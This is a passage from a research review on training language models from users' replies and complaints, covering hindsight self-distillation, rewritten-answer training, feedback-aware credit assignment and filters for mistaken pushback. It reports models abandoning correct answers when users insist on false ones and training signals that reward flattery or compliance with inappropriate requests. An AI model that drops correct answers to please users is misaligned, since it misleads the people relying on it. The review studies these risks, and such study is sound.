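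This is a form of self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger teacher model. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is extra information in its prompt, which here is the user's next message.

### How the model re-scores its answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A training step works as follows:

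1. The model reads the conversation so far, *x*, and writes an answer, *y*.
2. The user replies with a message, *o*.
3. The model reads a new prompt containing both *x* and *o*, and computes how probable each token of its original answer is under that prompt. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training reinforces the tokens that became more probable and penalizes those that became less probable.

The probabilities in step 3 form the hindsight distribution. The signal for each token *y*_i is the log-ratio of its two probabilities:

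*A*_i = log π(*y*_i | *x*, *o*, *y*_before) − log π(*y*_i | *x*, *y*_before)

Here *y*_before is the part of the answer before the token. On average, these updates move the model's ordinary probabilities toward the hindsight distribution.

Each token has its own signal, so a complaint can affect part of an answer without affecting the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to rewrite an email in a formal tone. The request makes words such as "Hey" and "Quick" much less probable, so training penalizes those words in particular, which a single low score for the whole email couldn't do.

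### When the user is wrong about Canberra

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model answers Canberra, which it had given a probability of 0.95, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The table shows two possible reactions to this reply and two to a valid correction. The numbers are invented, and each city counts as one token.

| Answer | User's correction | Probability before | Probability in hindsight | Log-ratio |
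|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | 0.95 | 0.30 | −1.15 |
| Canberra | Sydney | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Sydney | Canberra | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| Sydney | Canberra | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.03 |

If the mistaken correction lowers the probability of Canberra to 0.30, training penalizes the right answer by about 1.15. If the probability stays at 0.94, the model learns almost nothing. The method has no other check on whether the user or the model is right. In the last row, the model ignores a valid correction and keeps its error.

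The method therefore filters pushback only as well as the model already does in conversation, so it needs a model with high selectivity. In Nee and colleagues' test, SmolLM3-3B adopted every answer that users named, so it would probably carry users' mistakes into its training.

A related experiment supports this limit. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems using six teacher prompts, most of which added material such as error messages or solutions from other attempts. The more the added material improved the teacher's accuracy before training, the more the student gained (R² = 0.95). In the run they tracked over time, the student's accuracy gradually approached the teacher's. If the same relationship holds for misleading material, a model that answers less accurately after reading users'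 replies will get worse when it trains on them. A developer could check for such a drop before training by adding real user replies to questions with known answers and measuring how the model's accuracy changes.

One update changes a model only slightly, but many users may make the same mistake. The teacher is the current version of the model, so it changes as the student does. Suppose "No, it's Sydney" always reduces the odds of Canberra by the same factor. The first target for the probability of Canberra is 0.30, but once the model reaches 0.30, the same reply sets a new target below 0.01. A teacher frozen at the start of training would keep the target at 0.30.

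*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar feedback loop in a model trained to reason. As the student learned to write more confidently, it became a more confident teacher, and its performance fell further than with a frozen teacher. Such loops are a particular concern for systems that keep learning during use, such as *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which trains personal agents on users' corrections and repeated requests.

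### The link to the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an idealized argument that their method maximizes a reward the user never states. It rests on two main assumptions. The first is that users tend to send replies that serve their interests:

p(*o* | *x*, *y*) ∝ p(*o* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*))

Here *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) is the value to the user of continuing the conversation with *o*. The second assumption is that the model updates on the reply according to Bayes' rule:

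π(*y* | *x*, *o*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*) · p(*o* | *x*, *y*)

Combining the two and averaging over the replies the user might send gives

average of log [π(*y* | *x*, *o*) / π(*y* | *x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*),

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the user's average reward for the answer and *Z* makes the reply probabilities add up to 1. Apart from the *Z* term, answers that the user values more get a larger log-ratio.

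The method offers no protection against mistaken pushback, because the reward reflects what the user values. Someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will value the answer "Sydney". The same property makes the method good at learning personal taste. After Qwen3-4B trained on only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly answers, a judge model preferred its answers to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. The user's replies all favored the same style, much as replies from users who share a misconception would all favor the same wrong answer. However, a model's style is probably easier to change than a fact to which it assigns high probability.

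The second assumption also fits complaints badly. "No, it's Sydney" is a likelier reply to "Canberra" than to "Sydney", so a reader who applied Bayes' rule would raise the probability that the answer was "Canberra". The method can learn from complaints only if the model treats them as advice about what to answer, as instructed in the prompt template.

### Does the prompt make the model more credulous?

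The template starts with the original conversation, then introduces the reply as a future user message, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt." The original answer follows, and the model re-scores it token by token.

This wording probably makes the model more credulous, since the instruction is to use the reply, not to check it. Yao and colleagues found that mentioning an option in the prompt moved models toward it, even when nobody endorsed it. An explicit instruction to follow the message seems likely to add to that effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the prompt could also contain principles for interpreting feedback. For example, a developer could add that the user may be mistaken, then re-score the same answers with both prompts to see how much the wording matters.

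The template also puts the user's reply before the model's answer, like a hint, rather than after it as in a conversation. Flip rates measured in conversation are therefore only a rough guide to what the model will learn. A correction that names Sydney is still easy to interpret, but "That's wrong" on its own doesn't identify the rejected answer. The model may then simply assign a lower probability to the answer it would normally give, whether or not that answer is right.

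*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found a related problem in self-distillation on reasoning tasks. Quoting the faulty step showed the teacher where the error was, but the correction depended on an explanation of why the step was wrong. A user who only complains provides neither the faulty step nor the explanation.

A model that only re-scores old text also can't check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model may write before it answers. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated after a challenge, and it was usually right when it did. A correct answer should be better protected against pushback if it includes its working, because the model can then see the derivation when it re-scores the result.

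Even accurate feedback can penalize sound reasoning. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with two kinds of feedback. When the teacher saw a complete reference solution, nearly every token of the student's answer became less probable, even when the answer was fully correct, because the reference used different wording and steps. A critique that repeated the correct steps word for word and changed only the faulty ones penalized mainly the error. It also led to higher accuracy (35.8% against 30.6% at each method's best checkpoint), though on only 30 test problems. Just writing "This step is correct" wasn't enough to keep a step from being penalized. Few chatbot users write such careful critiques, so even a valid correction may teach the model to avoid some of its good reasoning.

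### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat chosen for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for correction. About 14,000 of its conversations had a follow-up turn, yielding about 50,000 exchanges for training. They then trained Qwen3-8B on a random WildChat sample of the same size, not filtered for feedback.

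| Benchmark for Qwen3-8B | Before training | WildFeedback | Unfiltered WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answer quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

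WildFeedback improved every score. The unfiltered sample produced smaller gains in answer quality and instruction following, and slightly lowered the score on mathematics and code. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The other models improved less consistently. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts, and two versions of OLMo 3 7B gained less than 2 points on any benchmark. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model can already interpret users' replies reliably.

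The logged answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the models in training were re-scoring text they hadn't generated. Copying that text doesn't explain the gains, because training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

The results are good evidence that the method can learn something useful from messy conversations, but weak evidence that it can cope with mistaken pushback. As in the tests of WildReward, none of the five benchmarks includes a user challenging a correct answer. The most relevant check was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after, with a standard error of 1.7 points. A large drop in truthfulness is therefore unlikely, but the test wouldn't detect damage to the model's knowledge of a few facts.

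### Irrelevant replies are easier to ignore than false ones

To test robustness, Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at how Qwen3-8B re-scored its answers when the next message was unrelated. In one example, the user asked for 27 × 4 after the model had drafted an email. The log-ratios were close to zero throughout the email, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the user's request.

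This is useful because most follow-up turns in WildChat are new requests. But a model that keeps its answer after every unrelated message could still accept every false correction, because unrelated messages, unlike "No, it's Sydney", don't propose a different answer.

A change of subject also sometimes raised probabilities slightly, mainly for tokens the model had been unsure of. When users overlook an error and move on, their next question might therefore reinforce the error a little.

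Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals. They worry about users who deliberately steer a model toward unsafe behavior, but a user who is sincerely mistaken can change the model in the same way.

### Why random errors are easier than shared ones

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test with false feedback. Its method, RICOL, also compares a model's probabilities with and without feedback, but the model controls an agent in a simple grid world instead of answering users.

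In the noise test, the agent had to reach a given object. It received feedback to either keep or change the action it had chosen, and the researchers flipped a share of these labels at random. RICOL still learned effectively when the feedback was 70% accurate, where 50% would be pure noise.

The researchers credit a term in the training objective that keeps each update close to the previous policy. The target is a blend of the old probabilities, π_old, and the probabilities with feedback in view, π_feedback:

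π_target ∝ π_old^(1 − α) · π_feedback^α

With α = 0.5, the target for Canberra in the earlier example would be 0.74 instead of 0.30. Smaller steps limit the damage a few false labels can do before true ones offset them, but they also slow down learning from valid corrections.

This works for random errors because they tend to cancel out. If 25 independent labels for the same action are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But suppose people share misconceptions that make everyone wrong on the same 30% of questions, and everyone is right on the rest. The labels are still 70% accurate overall, but all 25 are wrong on those questions, and smaller steps would only make the model learn the errors more slowly.

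Real pushback may also be much less accurate than 70%. A rough estimate from Huang's WildChat data is that only about 30% of it is valid. RICOL's feedback also confirmed good actions, whereas chatbot users seldom praise a right answer. If most pushback is mistaken, averaging it won't help unless the model gives much less weight to false objections than to valid ones.

### Later tests with false information

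*UniSD* (2026) gave the teacher wrong answers directly, by replacing the right answer in 5–20% of the worked examples the teacher saw for a set of science questions. Two versions of the method, which give more weight to a teacher's signal when it stays consistent across contexts, remained within 0.8 points of their accuracy with clean examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.2 points when its training targets contained the wrong answers.

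That is encouraging, because the false answers changed the teacher's probabilities but never became text for the student to copy. Still, at least 80% of the examples were correct, and none contained a user disputing the student's answer. The consistency check might also miss a popular misconception, since the teacher could be misled in every context.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) went further in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* by giving the teacher only wrong answers to mathematics problems. Some of the answers followed a fixed rule and others were random.

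| Answers shown to the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo-3-7B-Think accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Correct | 39.9% | 57.4% |
| Wrong, by a fixed rule | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Wrong, at random | 40.8% | 56.9% |

Qwen improved and OLMo got worse, whether or not the answers were true. The content of the answers seems to have had little effect on training, since correct ones didn't consistently lead to better results than wrong ones, so this result doesn't show that the models resist false feedback. The content probably mattered little because training in this study normally covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each response, while full responses averaged more than 18,000. The part that the teacher scored would seldom have included the final answer. In a short factual reply, the answer appears almost at once, so a false correction has a much more direct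 effect.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Kleine Buening and colleagues' method on logs with simulated user feedback. The average score rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 49.2 to 49.6, and fell for Ministral3-14B, from 49.8 to 48.7. Li and Pan's own method, SLIFT, reached 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. SLIFT first has the model split each user reply into separate points and classify each point as a requirement of the original task, an optional preference or unusable. Only the requirements change the model's default answers.

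SLIFT can therefore keep one user's wish for a cooking analogy from affecting everyone's answers. Real feedback needs this sorting because a judge model rated it fully usable for only 50.4% of tasks in logs from real users, compared with 97.0% in the simulated logs. But the model being trained also does the sorting. If it accepts the user's false correction about Sydney, it can classify that correction as a requirement and train on it.

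## Does training on users' complaints improve models despite the noise?

Self-distillation uses a complaint only to re-score the old answer. Developers can also give a model the complaint, have it write a new answer, and train on that. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. Liu and colleagues found that it improved results on short questions but hurt them on harder ones, and concluded that user feedback is a noisy learning signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in a 2026 paper that the feedback is useful and that automated judging misses the improvement.

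### Training on rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues took conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which the user's follow-up contained negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the original question again, either from scratch or after seeing the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 new answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on from-scratch answers to randomly chosen questions.

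GPT-4 graded the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions. WildBench has longer, more demanding requests from real users, and Liu and colleagues used 500 of them.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random questions, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
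| LMSYS, questions with complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, same questions, complaint in view | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random questions, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, questions with complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, same questions, complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on random questions also produced most of the gain. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered the score in all four, by as much as 20 points, and Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Complaints were also little help in choosing which questions to train on. When the answers were written from scratch, questions that had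 drawn complaints beat random ones only for Vicuna on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. They also point out that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. A model could learn to guess this way because, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the new training example pairs the original request with a vegan recipe.

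A reward model's scores fit this second explanation. Given only the original question, it scored the complaint-informed answer higher than the from-scratch one in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Given the complaint as well, it did so in 48% and 44% of cases. The complaint-informed answers responded to the complaints but were often worse answers to the original question.

However, the comparison is flawed because GPT-4o-mini saw the old answer only when it also saw the complaint. Weaker models had written most of the old answers, so the revised versions may have inherited some of those answers' weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also didn't check which complaints were valid, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from users who were wrong.

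Liu and colleagues got mixed results from simply rewarding praise and penalizing complaints. They used KTO, a training method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral gained, especially from WildChat (5.08 on MT-Bench and 11.7 on WildBench), but far less than it did from imitating GPT-4o-mini. Rewarding praise may partly explain the poor results, because users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request, so the training can reward answers the model should have refused to give.

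### The case against the judges

To test whether complaints help, Don-Yehiya and colleagues created errors with known corrections. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, including programming, mathematics and logic problems. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer: one reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one inverted a logical condition. People checked 64 of the copies and found that 92% were clearly wrong.

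Gemini also wrote three complaints about each error. One gave the fix, one pointed to the problem without fixing it, and one stated only that the model was wrong. A model then revised the faulty answer, once with a complaint and once without. Both revisions started from the same text, which avoids the flaw in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw the fix, judged whether each revision had repaired the error.

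| Complaint | Errors repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points to the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, the paper's main text instead reports a rise from 42.7% to 77.9%, but the gain exceeds 30 points either way. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

Complaints that included the correction eliminated about two thirds of the errors each model would otherwise have missed. Just writing "wrong" eliminated only about a fifth to a quarter of them. When the error reversed cause and effect, writing "wrong" lowered Gemini's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6%.

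Don-Yehiya and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of real feedback. According to the judge, Gemini resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen did so in 53% with it and 26% without it. But when the judge compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint, it more often preferred the one written without feedback. For Gemini, it preferred that revision in 55% of cases and the one written with feedback in 33%, and the rest were ties.

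The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback solved the problem and the other did not. A reliable judge should nearly always prefer the revision with feedback in these cases.

| | Judge prefers the repaired answer, Gemini's revisions | Judge prefers the repaired answer, Qwen's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% | 80.8% |
| Real feedback | 34% | 54% |

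Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models have trouble judging answers they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided and 72.2% when it needed the complaint.

That can't be the whole explanation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original o3 answer with its faulty copy, it preferred the original about 97–99% of the time. Even if all its misses were among the hard cases in the table, they would account for at most about half of its failures on Gemini's planted errors. The judge could usually spot an error when nothing else differed, but often missed it when the two answers also differed in wording and structure. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, and the judge seems to have rewarded those changes.

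### Why the reply doesn't settle the question

Biased judges could explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred answers written from scratch. Bias is a less convincing explanation for the drop on WildBench, where GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to new questions. GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where the models' scores rose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model.

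The figures of 34% and 54% also depend on another automated verdict, on which revision solved the user's problem. That verdict agreed well with a human's on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but much less well on real feedback (0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the verdict. The sample of real feedback also excludes the feedback that Gemini considered specific to one user, which was about half of the total.

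A bigger gap is mistaken pushback, where users complain about right answers. The experiment's complaints are about planted errors, so they are all valid, and the experiment can't measure the harm from mistaken ones. On real data, a revision counts as successful if it does what the user wanted. If a user insists that February 1900 had 29 days, a revision that changes the correct 28 to 29 could count as successful. The judge's instructions mention new errors, so it might reject the revision, but only if it noticed the mistake.

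Even a little damage to right answers could cancel the benefit of complaints. Suppose that 30% of complaints are valid, the rough estimate from Huang's WildChat data, and that every complaint suggests a correction. Of 100 complaints, 30 concern wrong answers, and Gemini repairs about 2.8 more of those than it would without feedback. The other 70 concern right answers, and if complaints make Gemini spoil more than 4% of these, they do more harm than good. The break-even point is about 14% for Qwen3-8B, and about 1.5% for Gemini if users just write "wrong". In Nee and colleagues' test, most models abandoned more than 4% of their right answers after a wrong suggestion. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could measure this damage by adding complaints to the original o3 answers.

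### Filtering the rewrites

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from training on rewritten answers. Their method, RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), uses WildChat messages in which users return to the same task with feedback. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages as this type. Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the earlier answer using the message, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training prompt includes a short profile of the user's preferences, which a model writes from past conversations.

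The researchers use a reward model to filter the pairs, discarding any in which it scores the rewrite below the original. They also discard pairs if the original is short or scores very poorly, or if the two scores are far apart, because they regard these as signs of an unclear request. Filtering increased the gain from training from 2.5 to 23.4 points in a test based on users' preferences, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. The filter can reject a rewrite that adopts a user's false claim, but only if the reward model scores the original, correct answer higher.

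Jin and colleagues also trained a version on rewrites produced without the old answer or the user's feedback. The comparison shows how much the feedback added:

| Test | Before training | Rewrites without feedback | Rewrites with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserEval (predicted user preference) | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answer quality) | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

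Training without user feedback produced nearly all of the improvement on the two general benchmarks. The feedback added more on UserEval, where OpenAI's o3 predicts which answer a particular user would prefer. Much of what the model learned from the feedback may therefore have been users' preferences.

RLHI's training data may also contain mistaken pushback that wasn't in the original logs. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, Jin and colleagues replaced the logged ChatGPT answers with Llama answers but kept the users' messages. A user's valid complaint about a ChatGPT answer could then follow a Llama answer without the error.

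The researchers had no public logs of suitable conversations for reasoning tasks, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to math problems in which human annotators had marked the errors. The simulated user pointed out the first faulty step, for example by writing that step 3 seemed to contain an error, but didn't correct it. After training on the rewrites, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. On GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, it rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, even though all the training problems were in math.

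This suggests that a complaint can be useful without containing the answer. But every complaint was valid, because the simulated users objected only to errors that annotators had confirmed. The reasoning experiment also lacked a comparison with rewrites made without feedback, so the complaints may account for only part of the 5.3-point gain.

### Combining reactions with a verified outcome

Some tasks have outcomes a program can check, so training doesn't have to rely on the user's opinion alone. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and change records in a database. After each conversation, a program checks whether the task succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning then gives every step the same credit, including mistakes that the agent later repaired.

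Their method, FACA (feedback-aware credit assignment), adjusts the credit for each step according to the user's next reaction. A step scores +1 if the user confirms a proposal, supplies requested information or ends the conversation satisfied. It scores −1 if the user disputes the proposal, asks for clarification or changes their mind. Vague replies score 0. The agent tries each task several times, and the credit for a step is

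*A* = *A*_outcome + 0.5 · *A*_reaction.

Each term is the difference between the attempt's score and the average across attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The reaction term compares only reactions at the same point in the conversation.

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with training on the outcome alone, using three runs of each. FACA raised the average success rate across nine test domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on the smaller model, assigning reactions at random or attaching them to the wrong step erased the gain, so the content and timing of the reactions mattered.

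Most of the improvement came from two sets of telecom tasks, on which the larger model's scores rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Across the other seven domains, the average gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger. In the telecom tasks, users change settings on their own phones and report what happens, so their replies contain direct evidence of whether the agent's advice worked.

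The experiment included few complaints. In a run where the researchers recorded every reaction, only 2.8% were challenges. Mistaken challenges were probably even rarer, because the researchers told the simulator to challenge wrong proposals. The simulator also labeled its own reactions, which removed the errors a detector would make. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a user may still challenge a correct refusal.

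The verified outcome doesn't fully protect the agent in that case. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so the outcome term is +1 for each success. At one step, seven users confirm and the eighth disputes a correct refusal in an attempt that later succeeds. The reaction term for the refusal is about −2.6, so its total credit is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, and training discourages it. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the outcome term is zero and only the reactions count. This happened in 39% of task groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger.

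Relying on reactions alone is riskier. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models trained every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. On customer-service tasks from the same family of benchmarks, the users couldn't see the database and often thanked the agent for work it had failed to do, so 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. But it also fell, to 13%, when the model trained only on verified successes, so misplaced thanks can't explain the whole decline.

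A simulated shopping task gives clearer evidence of the damage. Kongsilp ran 20 trials in which the model learned from users' reactions. In seven, it trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores near zero. None of the other 13 collapsed this way. The false labels here were praise for failures, not complaints about successes. There were at most six training examples on the first night, so one false label could outweigh everything else the model had learned.

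### Evidence from deployed products

Companies can test whether training on user reactions improves a product, but their usual measures track satisfaction more closely than correctness. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training a coding model on responses from users of the company's code editor. In a test against the previous version, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Cursor calls the training objective noisy and needs large batches of data to make progress. Its users can run the model's code, so their complaints are probably better evidence of an error than most user complaints.

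*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of building a chatbot, reports less encouraging results. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with their usual reward model in a small study, but the developers found them unsuitable as a direct reward. The models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation, so a good answer to an annoyed user could score poorly. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. The developers used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

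### The missing flip rates

None of these studies measured how often a model abandoned right answers before and after training on complaints. WildReward's benchmark gains, and those that Kleine Buening and colleagues report for self-distillation, don't show this either. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 85% to 88% but also raises the share of right answers it abandons when challenged from 10% to 20%. An ordinary benchmark would show a 3-point gain. But if users wrongly dispute every right answer, the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer and keeps it falls from 76.5% to 70.4%.

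UserEval includes replies to follow-up turns, but it rewards what the user would probably prefer, so a reply that concedes to a mistaken user could win. FACA's results on airline tasks offer some indirect reassurance, because some of these tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, and average success across the airline tasks rose at least slightly with FACA at both model sizes. However, the scores don't separate the tasks that require refusal from the others.

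Researchers can measure the flip rate directly, as Yao and colleagues did for open models at several stages of training. But training on complaints could lower the flip rate simply by making a model firmer about everything, including its errors. A fair test would compare answers that the model held equally firmly before and after training, and would also measure the update rate on wrong answers.

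## How can mistaken pushback be kept out of the training data?

Developers can try to discard mistaken complaints before training. Suppose a filter keeps a share *v* of the valid complaints and a share *m* of the mistaken ones. Then

odds that a kept complaint is valid = (valid complaints / mistaken complaints) × (*v* / *m*).

Huang's WildChat data gives a rough estimate that 30% of complaints are valid. If so, there are 3 valid complaints for every 7 mistaken ones, and a filter must keep valid complaints at 21 times the rate of mistaken ones for 90% of the kept complaints to be valid. Such a filter can use evidence from outside the conversation, from the complaint itself, from a judge model, from other users or from the same user's history.

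### Checking the answer independently

The strongest evidence comes from a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A developer can use a calendar program to settle the dispute about February 1900, or run code to see whether it works. If the answer passes, the developer leaves the complaint out of the training data.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much an agent can gain from feedback that is always right. Their agent handled requests from simulated bank customers, and a program compared the final state of the bank's database with the correct one. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agent wrote lessons into an external memory after each conversation. When told only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large solved 1.6 times as many tasks as it did without the memory. When given the correct solution after each failure, it solved 2.6 times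 as many. Each task came up four times, so the agent could apply a lesson to the same task that had produced it. When the agent knew only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but was not allowed to guess at the right action. A developer could likewise use complaints that offer no correction only as evidence of what to avoid.

Most chatbot conversations, including the many requests for help with writing, contain nothing so easy to check. A check can also test the wrong thing. For example, code can pass its tests without doing what the user needed.

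If a language model checks answers against a source, the user's claim can distort its verdict. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports tests in which models had complete evidence but a user insisted on a wrong answer. On 523 questions, Nemotron lost 179 correct answers and gained 7, so its accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell by 3.5 points on 285 questions, which could be chance. A checker should therefore see the question, the answer and the source, but not the user's claim.

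Thorough checks are expensive, especially if an expert has to make them. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, reserve them for doubtful cases. Their method sends each answer to one of several cheap verifiers and combines the verifier's score with the share of the model's other attempts that reached the same answer. It accepts the answer if the combined score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and obtains the true verdict if the score falls in between. It also obtains the true verdict for a small random sample of the clear cases to detect when its thresholds are wrong. It adjusts the thresholds to keep the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects near chosen targets.

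With both error rates at 5%, a filter for complaints would keep 95% of the valid ones and 5% of the mistaken ones. If 30% of complaints are valid, as estimated, 89% of those kept would be valid. But the targets apply to averages over all answers, so the verifiers could reject every right answer to leap-year questions and still meet the target if they did well on other questions.

Once developers have a reliable way to check answers, pushback mainly helps them choose which answers to check. If 10% of answers are wrong, they would find about 10 errors in 100 random answers, and about 12 to 16 in 100 answers that drew pushback, based on the likelihood ratios in Huang's main sample.

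### What the complaint contains

Some complaints include evidence, unlike a bare "That's wrong." A user who pastes an error trace, the record a program prints when it crashes, has already run a test, and a user who cites a source gives the developer something to look up.

A developer could estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each kind of message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send error traces after 6% of wrong answers about code and 0.5% of right ones, and send a bare "wrong" after 10% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. The likelihood ratios are 12 for traces and 1.4 for a bare "wrong". If the model is right 90% of the time, 57% of the complaints with traces are valid, but only 14% of the bare ones are. Huang's data combine all kinds of pushback, so a minority of the messages may be much more informative than the low overall ratios suggest.

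Evidence in a message can still mislead. An error trace may come from a change the user made to the code, or from an outdated version of other software. A citation may be irrelevant or invented, so it helps only if someone checks the source. A filter that requires evidence also discards valid complaints from people who can see that an answer is wrong but can't document it.

### Reading users' reactions

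Kongsilp tested how well a filter works when it relies only on users' reactions, in 127 training runs of up to one simulated year each. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 purchases a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Before training, it scored about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of other purchases. When the judge accepted attempts based on their true outcomes, the model's score reached about 63 within two weeks.

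Kongsilp compared this with a separate small model that read the user's request, the next message and what the user did next, but never saw the purchase. This reader could rate an attempt as right, acceptable, in need of adjustment or wrong, or it could abstain. The shopping model learned nothing from an attempt on which the reader abstained. Kongsilp built three versions of the reader, each to fix a weakness in the one before:

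| Version | How it learned to read reactions | Simulated users | Scores of the five runs after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
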